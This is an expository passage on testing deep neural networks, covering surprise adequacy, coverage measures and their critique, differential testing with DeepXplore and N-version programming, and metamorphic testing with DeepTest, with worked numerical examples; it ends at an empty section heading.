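Boundary coverage records whether an activation fell outside its training range, but not how far. Counting measures are also poor at comparing single inputs. Under multisection coverage with 1,000 sections per neuron, an input that keeps every neuron inside its training range always covers exactly 0.1% of the sections, and one that pushes some neurons outside covers less. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) raised these objections and proposed *surprise adequacy*, which measures how far an input's activations lie from those produced by the training data.

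### Likelihood and distance

Surprise adequacy starts from an input's *activation trace*, the list of activations it produces in a chosen set of neurons, usually one layer. The tester records the traces of all training inputs and compares each new input's trace with them.

*Likelihood-based surprise adequacy*, or LSA, estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new one. It places a bell curve over each training trace and averages the heights of the curves at the new trace. If that average is f(x), then

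LSA(x) = −log f(x)

Suppose the layer has one neuron whose activations on three training inputs were 1, 2 and 3, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. At a new activation of 2, the curves' average height is 0.294 and the surprise is 1.2. At 6, the average height is 0.0015 and the surprise is 6.5. For a classifier, Kim and colleagues used only the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as the new input, because a picture can be unusual for a car without being unusual overall.

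*Distance-based surprise adequacy*, or DSA, is a ratio of two distances. The tester finds a, the nearest training trace with the same predicted class as the new input x, and then b, the training trace nearest to a from any other class:

DSA(x) = (distance from x to a) / (distance from a to b)

Take a layer of two neurons, with training cars at (1, 1) and (7, 1) and a training face at (11, 1). The network classifies three new inputs as cars:

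| New trace | Nearest car | Distance to it | Distance from that car to the face | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (1, 1) | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| (7, 3) | (7, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| (1, 6) | (1, 1) | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

The first two inputs are equally far from a known car, but (7, 3) gets a higher score because its nearest car is close to a face. Kim and colleagues reasoned that inputs near the boundary between two classes make more valuable tests. The ratio doesn't work for a network that predicts a steering angle, because such a network has no classes.

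Accuracy was lower on the more surprising test images, both on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Kim and colleagues also used surprise to tell adversarial examples from ordinary test images. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%, DSA scored between 97% and 99% on MNIST and between 72% and 93% on CIFAR-10 across five attacks.

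The choice of layer can reverse the result. For Carlini–Wagner images of digits, LSA scored 99% in the network's first layer but 38% in its last hidden layer, where the adversarial images were less surprising than the ordinary ones. Scores can also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same digit classifier 100 times and found that LSA's score on adversarial images ranged from 88% to 96%, while DSA's varied by only about two percentage points. On images with more realistic damage, such as altered contrast, LSA averaged 78% and DSA 84%.

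### Dividing surprise into buckets

Each adequacy score describes a single input. To score a whole test suite, Kim and colleagues set an upper limit U, divided the scale from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and defined *surprise coverage* as the share of buckets that contain the score of at least one test. With U = 1 and n = 5, the scores of the three inputs in the table fall in the first bucket (up to 0.2) and the third (0.4 to 0.6), so surprise coverage is 2/5, or 40%.

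The scale needs an upper limit because surprise has no maximum and extremely surprising inputs may be irrelevant, like a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier. Kim and colleagues used 1,000 buckets and set the limits by hand. They chose 2 for DSA on both image collections, but the limits for LSA ranged from 5 to 2,000 depending on the network.

Each test covers at most one bucket, so covering 1,000 buckets takes at least 1,000 tests. Inputs with the same score count only once, however different they are. In the example, the two inputs with a score of 0.5 cover a single bucket, although one lies near the boundary with faces and the other lies far from all the training data.

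Adding 5,000 adversarial examples to the 10,000 MNIST test images raised distance-based surprise coverage from 46.0% to 72.3%. This is weak evidence because the experiment, like the DeepGauge one, had no control group of ordinary images.

Kim and colleagues also retrained networks on 100 adversarial examples drawn from narrower or wider ranges of surprise. The largest improvement they reported, 77.5%, is relative. Accuracy on one kind of adversarial digit was 15.6% after retraining on examples from the lowest quarter of the scale and 27.7% with examples from the whole scale. The whole scale gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons. However, drawing images at random from the whole scale is close to ordinary random selection. The experiment therefore shows that unsurprising images alone are a poor choice for retraining, but not that selecting by surprise beats selecting at random.

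### Ranking inputs for labelling

Surprise has a more practical use when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, studied a Hyundai network that assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as "lane" or "vehicle". They estimated that having three people label every frame in one second of video would cost $300 to $600 at Google Cloud's public prices. If the network is usually right on unsurprising images, engineers can label those last or skip them. Kim and colleagues reported that this could cut labelling costs by up to 50% with negligible error in evaluating the network.

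LSA was too slow for this job because it compares each new trace with every training trace. They replaced it with the Mahalanobis distance, which needs only a summary of the training traces:

MDSA(x) = √((α − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (α − μ))

Here α is the new trace, μ is the average training trace for the class, and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together. For a single neuron, the formula gives the number of standard deviations between the new activation and the average. If the average is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, an activation of 10 scores 3.

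A network's output contains a warning sign that takes less computation. The last layer of most classifiers, called *softmax*, produces one number per class, and the numbers add up to 1 like probabilities. If the highest is only slightly above the next, the network is uncertain. Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, ranked digit images by the uncertainty of the softmax output, by DSA, and by how much the output varied when they switched off neurons at random. On a scale where a perfect ranking gets 100, the three methods scored 94.8, 94.3 and 93.6 on their most accurate network, and 87.9, 88.1 and 88.0 on their least accurate one. Comparing inputs with the training data therefore gave DSA almost no advantage over softmax uncertainty.

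Weiss and Tonella ran a much larger comparison in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022). They set out to replicate results for DeepGini, a score that Yang Feng and colleagues proposed in 2020. DeepGini is 1 minus the sum of the squared softmax outputs. For outputs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54, and for the more confident outputs 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 0.185. Weiss and Tonella added a simpler score, 1 minus the highest output, which is 0.4 for the first set of outputs and 0.1 for the second.

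They compared 39 ranking methods on four datasets, training 100 networks for each. Their score measures how early the wrongly classified inputs appear in the ranking, and a random order gets about 50%:

| Ranking method | Digits (%) | Corrupted digits (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Film reviews (%) | Time for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 38.6 | 45.0 | 48.6 | 26.5 | 11 s |
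| DSA | 92.5 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 1,060 s |
| MDSA | 89.9 | 68.6 | 56.1 | 65.8 | 60 s |
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 1 s |
| 1 minus highest output | 98.2 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 1 s |

The simplest score matched DeepGini and beat every version of surprise on these four test sets, in about a thousandth of the time DSA took. Scores cannot be compared across columns, because the highest possible score falls as failures become more common. The CIFAR-10 networks got about 31% of the images wrong, so even a perfect ranking would have scored only about 85%. With only two classes, DeepGini and the simplest score always produce the same order, so they had to tie on the film reviews.

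Surprise measures worked better for choosing retraining data. On corrupted digits, retraining on randomly chosen images raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.5%. Compared with random choice, choosing by DSA added 0.8 percentage points and choosing by the highest output added 0.9. Across the datasets, Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DSA and the uncertainty scores for this purpose.

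Their results are less encouraging for surprise coverage. Ranking the digits to fill as many surprise buckets as possible scored about 65%, compared with 92.5% for ranking by DSA itself. This makes sense because filling the buckets means picking unsurprising inputs as well as surprising ones. Evidence that surprise finds failures therefore does not support requiring a suite to cover the whole scale of surprise.

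Weiss and Tonella used corrupted inputs because adversarial examples would have favoured the softmax scores. Many attacks stop as soon as a wrong class scores highest, which leaves the top outputs close together and makes the image easy to flag. But Byun and colleagues noted that an attack can also produce a wrong answer with 99% confidence. A softmax score would put that image near the bottom of the list.

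### Spread within a layer

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, argued that the problem was using buckets and thresholds at all. They set out eight requirements for a coverage measure. Four concern the activations. A measure should treat them as continuous numbers, capture correlations between neurons, describe how a layer's outputs are distributed, and respond to how densely they cluster. The other four are practical. A measure should be able to use the training data, run as matrix arithmetic on modern hardware, update cheaply when a new test arrives, and need no settings from the user.

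By their assessment, no earlier measure met all eight, so they proposed *neural coverage*, or NLC, which measures how widely a test suite spreads out a layer's activations. The variance of a neuron is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their means, and is positive if they tend to rise together. For a layer of m neurons,

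NLC of the layer = (1/m²) × the sum of |cov(i, j)| over all pairs of neurons i and j

where cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. The network's NLC is the sum over its layers.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two tests produce the activations (0, 1) and (4, 3). Both neurons have a mean of 2. The variances are 4 and 1, and the covariance is ((−2)(−1) + (2)(1))/2 = 2. The formula includes the covariance twice, once for each order of the pair, so the layer's NLC is (4 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.25.

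To evaluate NLC, Yuan and colleagues built test suites they believed they could rank in advance. One suite had 10,000 different CIFAR-10 test images, and another had 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images. They argued that a good measure should score the first suite higher. On ResNet50, the different images raised 100-section coverage by 8.5 percentage points over the training data, while the noisy copies raised it by 27.0. NLC rose by 1.03 for the different images and 0.05 for the copies.

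They also altered 1,000 test images with adversarial methods, keeping only changes that did not affect the network's answers. They argued that these images should score lower than the full test set because the altered images cause no new errors and the full set is ten times larger. The altered images did score lower on NLC in every case. On boundary coverage, they scored higher than the full set for all three networks when the changes came from the Carlini–Wagner method.

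NLC also did well as a guide for generating tests. When Yuan and colleagues mutated CIFAR-10 images and kept those that raised NLC, the network misclassified 8,716 of the 10,000 resulting images, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 produced by random mutation.

### The 2026 critique

In 2026, Kim and colleagues challenged the design of NLC and the way Yuan and colleagues had ranked their test suites. Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had helped invent surprise adequacy. The group accepted that the test-generation experiment was properly designed, but argued that NLC is not a coverage measure.

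Their main example needs only one neuron. Two tests produce activations of +10 and −10, which have a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger suite therefore scores lower, even though it contains every test in the smaller one.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed that variance can fall, and their remedy was to update the score only when it rises. But the score then depends on the order of the tests:

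| Order | Score after the first pair | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| ±10, then ±5 | 100 | 100 |
| ±5, then ±10 | 25 | 62.5 |

The program discards the ±5 tests in the first order and keeps all four tests in the second. The remedy stops the score from falling during a run, but a larger suite can still score lower than a smaller one. The two ±10 tests alone score 100, while all four tests in the second order score 62.5.

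To see whether this matters in practice, the critics shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three networks on two datasets. The lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Without shuffling, the score was the same every time. A gap of 10% could easily hide the effect of adding a few useful tests.

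NLC also has no upper bound, so a tester cannot turn it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. Yuan and colleagues accepted this and advised developers to push the score as high as they could. The scale is arbitrary too. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden layer's incoming weights and biases by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes that layer's NLC 100 times larger without changing any of the network's outputs.

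Differences in scale between layers also distort the total. In the critics' experiments, the last layer accounted for more than 89% of NLC in every case, so the total gives little of the promised layer-by-layer information. They recommended reporting each layer separately.

Adding up absolute values discards much of the covariance matrix too. The critics gave two matrices for a layer of three neurons:

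| | Variance of each neuron | Covariance of 1 and 2 | Covariance of 2 and 3 | Covariance of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First matrix | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second matrix | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the first, each neuron is weakly correlated with the next. In the second, neurons 1 and 3 are more strongly correlated and neuron 2 is independent of both. The absolute values add up to 16 in each case, so NLC is 16/9, or about 1.8.

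The critics suggested using the determinant instead, which measures the volume that the activations spread over. It is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. They admitted that it takes more computation and would not fix NLC's other problems. Another weakness is that the determinant is zero if any neuron never varies or if two neurons are perfectly correlated. In the two-test example it is 4 × 1 − 2 × 2 = 0, although both neurons changed.

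The critics also objected to the ranking of test suites. Yuan and colleagues assumed that coverage should follow variety in one experiment and the ability to reveal faults in the other, but these are different aims. Variety also depends on what one compares, since noisy copies of 100 images may look repetitive to a person but still produce varied activations. The critics made noisy copies of 100 images chosen from different clusters of activations, and the average pattern of activations stayed close to that of the full test set. When the 100 images came from a single cluster, the average was over 140 times further away, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions. Noisy copies can therefore produce varied activations, but 100 images still contain at most 100 scenes, and the average may not show which activations are missing.

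For the second ranking, the critics used 101 mutants, which are copies of a network with deliberately inserted faults. The ordinary CIFAR-10 test set exposed 44 of them, and a set of adversarially altered images that kept their original predictions exposed 46. The critics explained that the alterations move images closer to the boundaries between classes, where a network's faults are more likely to be exposed.

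A difference of two mutants is too small to show that the altered images are better tests, but it undermines the assumption that they must be worse. However, Kim and colleagues do not give the size of the altered set in this experiment, and the original ranking depended partly on the ordinary set being ten times larger.

### What a coverage measure must satisfy

The critique relies on three conditions that ordinary code coverage meets without any special effort:

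- *Monotonicity*: if suite Y contains every test in suite X, then Y's coverage is at least as high as X's.
- *Order independence*: running the same tests in a different order gives the same coverage.
- *Boundedness*: coverage has a known maximum, so a tester can set a target and tell how far away it is.

Counting how many targets on a fixed list a suite has reached satisfies all three. For example, if the range from −10 to 10 is divided into five equal sections, activations of +10 and −10 reach two of them, or 40%. Adding +5 and −5 brings the total to four, or 80%, regardless of the order in which the activations occur. Kim, Feldt and Yoo had used the same method in 2018 to turn surprise, which has no upper limit, into surprise coverage.

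Dividing activations into sections loses precision. With those five sections, activations of 7 and 10 count as the same behaviour, but 5.9 and 6.1 count as different. Narrower sections lose less information, but with enough of them nearly every test reaches a new one, and coverage becomes little more than a count of the tests. Someone must also choose the number of sections, which violates Yuan and colleagues' requirement that a measure need no settings.

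The critics left open whether a continuous measure could avoid this trade-off, and suggested measuring the volume that the activations occupy. For one neuron, that could be the distance between its lowest and highest activations. The ±10 tests give a distance of 20, and including the ±5 tests leaves it at 20 whichever tests run first, so the measure is monotonic and independent of order. But it doesn't increase when the ±5 tests explore the middle of the range, and it has no maximum unless the neuron's activation is bounded. For a layer of a thousand neurons, the tester would need the volume of a region in a thousand dimensions, which is hard to compute and even harder to express as a percentage.

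## Differential testing: disagreement between networks as a sign of error

Measures of coverage, surprise and spread don't show whether an output is right, so DeepXplore checks outputs by *differential testing*. It compares networks built for the same task, using them as pseudo-oracles for one another, and treats disagreement as a sign of error. If three networks classify the same picture as 4, 4 and 9, at least one of them is wrong, and the tester knows this without labelling the picture.

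### From compilers to networks

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes using the method on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. McKeeman's tools generated random C programs, ran each one through several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler gave a different result from the rest, it might have a bug. One compiler, for instance, rejected the legal expression `1==1==1`. The method uses a lot of computer time but saves people from working out the right answer to every test.

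Two compilers can also differ when both are right, because the C standard leaves some behaviour up to the compiler. When a test produced a difference, McKeeman therefore reran it with extra checks and discarded it if the generated program had broken the standard's rules. Image classifiers have no such standard, so when two of them disagree, a person has to decide which one is wrong, or whether the picture has a right answer.

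### DeepXplore's search

Accurate networks seldom disagree on ordinary test images. The three digit-reading networks that Pei and colleagues tested made between 104 and 167 errors each on the 10,000 MNIST test images, so they can disagree on 412 of them at most. DeepXplore instead alters images until the networks disagree:

1. Take a *seed*, an unlabelled input that all the networks assign to the same class, c.
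2. Pick one network, j, at random.
3. Pick a neuron, n, that no test has activated so far.
4. Calculate the gradient of the objective below with respect to the input.
5. Adjust the gradient so that the change stays within set limits.
6. Move the input one step in that direction.
7. If network j now gives a different class from the others, save the input and go on to the next seed. Otherwise, return to step 3.

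The search stops when the saved inputs reach a chosen level of neuron coverage. The objective is

objective(x) = Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

where Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's confidence that x belongs to class c, the sum runs over every network except j, and fₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n. Raising the objective keeps the other networks confident in the original class, lowers network j's confidence in it, and activates the unused neuron. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance the three aims. For images, Pei and colleagues used λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.1 and a step of 10 brightness levels out of 255.

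Here is one step with those settings, for two networks that sort two-pixel images into "car" and "face". Both classify the seed as a car, and the search will try to change network B's classification. The neuron counts as activated when its output exceeds 0.25.

| | Value at the seed | Change per level of pixel 1 | Change per level of pixel 2 | Value after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A's confidence in "car" | 0.70 | +0.004 | +0.002 | 0.64 |
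| Network B's confidence in "car" | 0.56 | +0.006 | +0.004 | 0.46 |
| Activation of the unused neuron | 0.20 | +0.010 | −0.020 | 0.30 |
| Objective | 0.16 | −0.001 | −0.004 | 0.21 |

The last row combines the other three. For pixel 1, the gradient is 0.004 − 0.006 + 0.1 × 0.010 = −0.001. Suppose the tester allows only changes in lighting, so both pixels must change by the same amount. The average gradient is negative, so the program darkens both by 10 levels. Network B's confidence in "car" falls below one half and its answer becomes "face", while network A still answers "car". The neuron also passes its threshold. The program saves the darker image as a test.

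The example works because the neuron was already slightly active. A ReLU neuron at zero has a gradient of zero, so the third term cannot guide the search toward activating it. Pei and colleagues set the threshold to 0 in their main experiment, so every inactive ReLU neuron was at exactly zero and had this problem.

The limits in step 5 are there to keep the input realistic. For images, the tester can choose between three kinds of change:

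- making the whole picture lighter or darker by the same amount;
- altering the pixels inside one small rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens;
- darkening several tiny square patches, like specks of dirt.

For Android apps, the program may add entries to the manifest, the file that declares an app's components and permissions, but it may not delete entries or change the code. The app should then work as before, so a malicious app should still be malicious.

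### What the search found

Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, with 2,000 seeds per run. For images, they allowed only changes in lighting.

| Task | Networks | Disagreements found |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073, 1,968 and 827 |
| Photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969, 1,976 and 1,996 |
| Steering a car | Three versions of DAVE-2 | 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 |
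| Malicious PDF files | Two, three and four hidden layers | 1,103, 789 and 1,253 |
| Malicious Android apps | Three small networks | 2,000 each |

In the best-known case, the DAVE-2 network correctly steered left on one road image but steered right, towards the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy. The road had not changed, so this is plainly a serious error.

The counts are harder to interpret. For nine of the 15 networks, the search succeeded on more than 90% of the seeds, so the total depends largely on how many seeds the tester supplies. The counts also do not track accuracy. LeNet-4 is slightly more accurate than LeNet-1 but has nearly twice as many disagreements, and ResNet50 is the most accurate of the three photograph classifiers but has the most disagreements.

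A disagreement proves that some network is wrong only if the input has exactly one right answer. A driver can often pass an obstacle safely on either side, and a digit may become unreadable if the image is changed enough. Sekhon and Fleming (2019) ran DeepXplore's code for *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* and saw it flag inputs that the networks had handled correctly and miss errors that all the networks shared. They gave no counts for either problem.

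### Mistakes in common

Pei and colleagues acknowledged that differential testing cannot catch a mistake that every network makes. They thought this mattered little in practice because most networks are built and trained independently, and so are unlikely to all make the same mistake. That would be true if errors were statistically independent. Their three digit networks have error rates of 1.67%, 1.41% and 1.04%, so with independent errors all three would get only about one image in 400,000 wrong.

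Software engineers had already tested this assumption on ordinary programs. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

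Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In one pair, version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, also failed on all 323. Version 20 failed on only 936 inputs in a million, so the expected overlap would have been 0.3 inputs if the two programs had failed independently.

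The students had not copied from each other. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, a program can measure the angle they form, which may be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

Knight and Leveson also considered testing. Other engineers had proposed checking safety-critical software by running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed. This is differential testing. If the versions share faults, some of the accepted outputs will be wrong.

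Knight and Leveson's experiment used one fairly small program, and they warned that the result might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracy in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. No input made more than eight of the 27 programs fail, so differential testing across all 27 would have revealed every failure. Comparing only two or three programs could miss failures that they share, and DeepXplore compared only three networks.

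Neural networks have even more in common than the students' programs did, since developers often train them on the same data. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared the errors of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two designs that DeepXplore also tested. It reports that these two networks, trained on the same photographs, made more similar errors than two copies of ResNet-50 trained on different versions of the photographs. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), the errors of different image networks coincided more than those of different people.

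Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, measured how many images every network misclassifies. They trained 13 variants of ResNet-18, changing the design, the training settings or the random starting weights, and ran them on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The average variant got 31% wrong, and about 7,150 photographs (14.3%) were misclassified by all 13. If errors were independent and every photograph equally hard, there would almost certainly be no such photographs. In a test of 11 networks chosen to be radically different from one another, 11.5% of the photographs were misclassified by at least ten.

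Differential testing would miss fewer errors than these figures imply, because networks that are all wrong can still give different wrong answers. Some of the photographs are also mislabelled. On the photographs that only some networks got wrong, many pairs of networks made nearly independent errors, and comparing networks works best when their errors are independent.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time; they would have matched 33% of the time by choosing at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, so differential testing may miss a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve.

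### When the majority is wrong

A tester cannot tell from a disagreement alone which network is wrong. When Pei and colleagues needed labels for retraining, they used the networks' majority vote, assuming that the majority was more likely to be right.

DeepXplore's objective weakens the assumption that the majority is right. It rewards changes that keep all but one of the networks confident in the original class, so their agreement is partly a product of the search and poor evidence about the altered image. The original class can also be wrong. Suppose all three networks misclassify a 4 as a 9, and the search alters the image until one of them classifies it as a 4. DeepXplore saves this as a disagreement, and a majority vote marks the only correct network as wrong.

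Disagreement between models can reveal an error without showing which model made it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4%. So on about 14% of the questions, the vote went against a model that was right. A tester looking for disagreement would have flagged those questions, but labelling them by majority vote would have produced wrong labels.

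Voting can still help. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Even so, grouping the programs in threes and taking the majority output cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. Most of the recurring failures came from programs that computed the wrong kind of circle around three points.

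### Networks that are too alike

Two networks with nearly the same weights will give nearly the same answers, including the wrong ones. Pei and colleagues measured this by comparing a LeNet-1 with altered versions of itself, using 100 seeds for each comparison:

| Difference between the two networks | Average steps to the first disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1 training example | None within 1,000 steps |
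| 100 training examples | 616 |
| 10,000 training examples | 257 |
| 1 filter per layer | 70 |
| 4 filters per layer | 19 |

Every row used the same LeNet-1, with the same faults, but changing only its partner was enough to move the result from no disagreements to one within 19 steps. A count of disagreements therefore depends on the whole group of networks and cannot serve as a score for any one of them. Choosing a more different partner doesn't fully solve this, because a badly trained one would disagree often, mostly through its own errors. A developer needs a second network that is about as accurate as the first but makes different mistakes, and one may not exist for a specialised task.

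## Metamorphic testing: relations that should hold between outputs

*Metamorphic testing* needs only one network. The tester runs it on two related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be.

A common textbook example, which *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing* (2022) also uses, is a program that calculates sines. Few people could tell whether 0.932039 is the right answer for sin(1.2). But sin(x) equals sin(π − x) for every x, so the program should give the same answer for π − 1.2, which is about 1.941593. If it returns 0.931039 instead, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong, even without knowing the correct sine.

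### The definition

A *metamorphic relation* has two parts, one about inputs and one about outputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, writes it as Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ. For a program f, this means

if Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) holds, then Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)) must hold

In the sine example, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₂) = f(x₁). Testers call x₁ the source input and x₂ the follow-up input. Rₒ can also be a relation other than equality. Under sin(−x) = −sin(x), the follow-up output should be the negative of the source output.

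*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general definition, which allows any number of inputs and lets follow-up inputs depend on earlier outputs. Suppose a route planner returns a shortest route of 34 km from A to C, passing through B. The shortest routes from A to B and from B to C must then add up to 34 km, but the tester can't choose B until after the first run. The definition also requires the relation to be a *necessary property*, meaning that every correct program satisfies it.

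Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing*. They observed that testers usually set aside tests that reveal no error, although these tests can help in designing better ones. In one of their examples, a binary search program has a fault that makes it skip one item whenever it moves to the upper half of a sorted list. Asked for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly returns position 6. Searches for the numbers on either side, 18 and 40, should therefore return positions 5 and 7, but the program reports that neither number is in the list.

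### Early tests of classifiers

*Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (Christian Murphy and colleagues, 2008) listed properties that could serve as metamorphic relations for machine-learning programs. *Automatic Detection of Metamorphic Properties of Software* (Hasan, 2009) summarised them as six changes to the data: reordering it, reversing it, adding to it, removing part of it, adding a constant to its numbers, and multiplying its numbers by a constant.

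In *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (2010), Xie, Ho and colleagues applied 11 relations to two classifiers in Weka, a popular machine-learning package. Each input was a training set and one new case, and the output was the predicted class, so they were testing the learning program rather than one particular trained model.

They separated relations that every correct implementation must satisfy from those that users merely expect. One of the classifiers, k-nearest neighbours, gives a new case the most common label among the k training examples closest to it. A user might expect the answer to stay the same if a class the program didn't choose is deleted from the training data. Suppose k is 7 and the nearest examples are three cats, two dogs and two foxes, so the answer is "cat". If the tester deletes the foxes and the next two nearest examples are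 dogs, the dogs win by four to three. The answer changes even though the program has no fault. With k = 1, the deletion never removes the nearest example, so every correct implementation must satisfy the relation.

Violating a necessary relation reveals a fault, but violating an expected one may only show that the algorithm behaves in a way its users did not anticipate. Weka's k-nearest-neighbours program violated only expected relations, while its naive Bayes program, which classifies by estimating probabilities, violated several that Xie and colleagues considered necessary. The causes included rounding and a formula that gives some probability to classes with no training examples. With eight examples and six possible classes, an absent class gets (0 + 1)/(8 + 6), or about 7%. Statisticians often use this correction deliberately, so whether it is a fault depends on what the program was supposed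 to calculate.

Xie and colleagues also inserted faults at random to create faulty versions, or mutants, of each program. The relations caught 19 of 24 mutants of the first program and 20 of 26 of the second. One mutant calculated the distance between two examples from the last column alone, instead of adding up the differences for all the columns. On easy data its error rate was 1.55%, compared with 0.06% for the original, so an ordinary accuracy check would probably have missed the fault. Reordering the columns should not change the answer, but it changed the mutant's answer in 7.67% of the tests.

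Relations like these can also reveal faults in deep-learning code. *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) describes 19 relations that exposed eight problems that the usual training and validation had missed in a forecasting program already in use.

### DeepTest

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) tested trained networks instead of the code that trains them. The three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, turn camera images into steering angles and were entries in a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. No algorithm's definition determines how a trained network must respond to rain, so the relations here are of the expected kind. The steering angle should stay about the same when the lighting, the weather or the camera's position changes slightly.

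DeepTest has nine transformations. It changes brightness by adding a constant to every pixel and contrast by multiplying every pixel by one. It can also shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur the image, or add fog or rain with Photoshop filters. To combine them, it runs a greedy search guided by neuron coverage:

1. Take the most recently added image from a pile that starts with the seed images.
2. Apply two transformations with random settings. If a transformation has already worked on this image, use it as the first of the two; otherwise choose both at random.
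3. If the new image raises neuron coverage, save it as a test, add it to the pile and remember the two transformations.
4. If it doesn't, count a failed attempt. After a set number of failures, go on to the next image.

In the part of Chauffeur that processes images, 100 seed images covered 46% of the neurons. Applying seven transformations separately, with ten settings each, produced 7,000 images that covered 75%. The guided search reached 88% with 254 images. However, its images combined transformations while the 7,000 used one each, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the guidance. Randomly chosen combinations would have been a fairer comparison.

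### The tolerance

Requiring exactly the same angle would produce a flood of false alarms, because a car can safely steer a little more or a little less. Tian and colleagues therefore accepted an output if

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ · MSE

where θ̂ is the human-labelled angle for the original image, θₜ is the network's angle for the transformed image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester sets λ. The car's maximum steering angle is 25° either way, and the networks' outputs are angles divided by 25.

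For a network with an MSE of 0.06 and λ set to 5, the limit is 0.30. If the human label is 2° (0.08) and the network steers 15° (0.60) in added rain, the squared difference is 0.52² = 0.27 and the output passes. At 17° (0.68), the squared difference is 0.60² = 0.36 and DeepTest reports an error. The tolerance is 13.7°, more than half the steering range on either side.

The test also allows larger errors from less accurate networks. Based on the errors that Tian and colleagues measured, it allows Rambo to be off by 12.5° and Epoch by 17.7°, so the same mistake can count as a failure for Rambo but not for Epoch.

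DeepTest's formula compares the network's answer on the altered image with a human label rather than with the network's answer on the original image. If a network's steering angle is already 15° off on a clear road and stays the same in rain, its two outputs agree, but DeepTest may still attribute the error to the rain. The formula also requires labelled seed images, which would be unnecessary if it compared the network's two outputs.

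### Errors and false alarms

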